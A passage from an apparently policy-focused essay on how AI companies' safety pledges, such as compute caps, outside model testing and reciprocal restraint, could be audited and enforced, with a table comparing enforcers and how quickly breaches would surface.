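The United Nations (2025) considered the amount and allocation of computing power to be verifiable now or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Separating domestic audits from treaties makes the two views easier to reconcile. An auditor can read a cooperative company's logs and interview its staff today, and American courts can punish the company for lying.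 To verify a treaty, rival governments would need equipment that works even when the other side tries to deceive them.

### How soon a breach would come to light

If each report covered two weeks and an auditor took two more to check it, rivals would learn of an open breach within about a month. With the payoffs used earlier, companies could sustain mutual restraint despite that delay, even if the race had almost a 50 percent chance of ending each month. A company using hidden chips might escape notice for much longer. Employees could expose it sooner, and California's law protects those who report serious dangers.

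| Promise | Who could enforce it | When others might learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework and follow it | California and, from 2027, New York | At once if it is missing; otherwise after an incident, audit or leak |
| To have outsiders test every model | The FTC or a state, if the claim misled customers | After an investigation or leak, perhaps years later |
| To limit capabilities research to 15 percent of computing power | A regulator, if the company must report its use truthfully | About a month, or longer if the work is hidden |
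| To hold back while named rivals do | Mainly the rivals, by speeding up again | As soon as the rivals can see the company's pace |
| To pause if the risk becomes unacceptable | Nobody, unless a law defines the risk | Possibly never |

Dean and Larsen suggest including the reports in the framework California requires, and later in financial disclosures or a binding regulation with larger penalties. If the reports are in none of these, an auditor could still expose a false one, but the company might suffer only damage to its reputation.

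Discovering a breach quickly matters most for reciprocal pledges, because rivals can respond without waiting for a court. For an unconditional pledge, a fine imposed two years later can still deter a breach if it is large and likely enough, unless the company expects to win the AI race before then.

Audited reports could also give companies a lawful way to match each other. Each could adopt its own cap, publish its figures, and read its rivals' reports before deciding independently whether to keep its cap. A contract that made each cap depend on the others would make each company's promise clearer, but it could raise the same antitrust problem as a joint pause.
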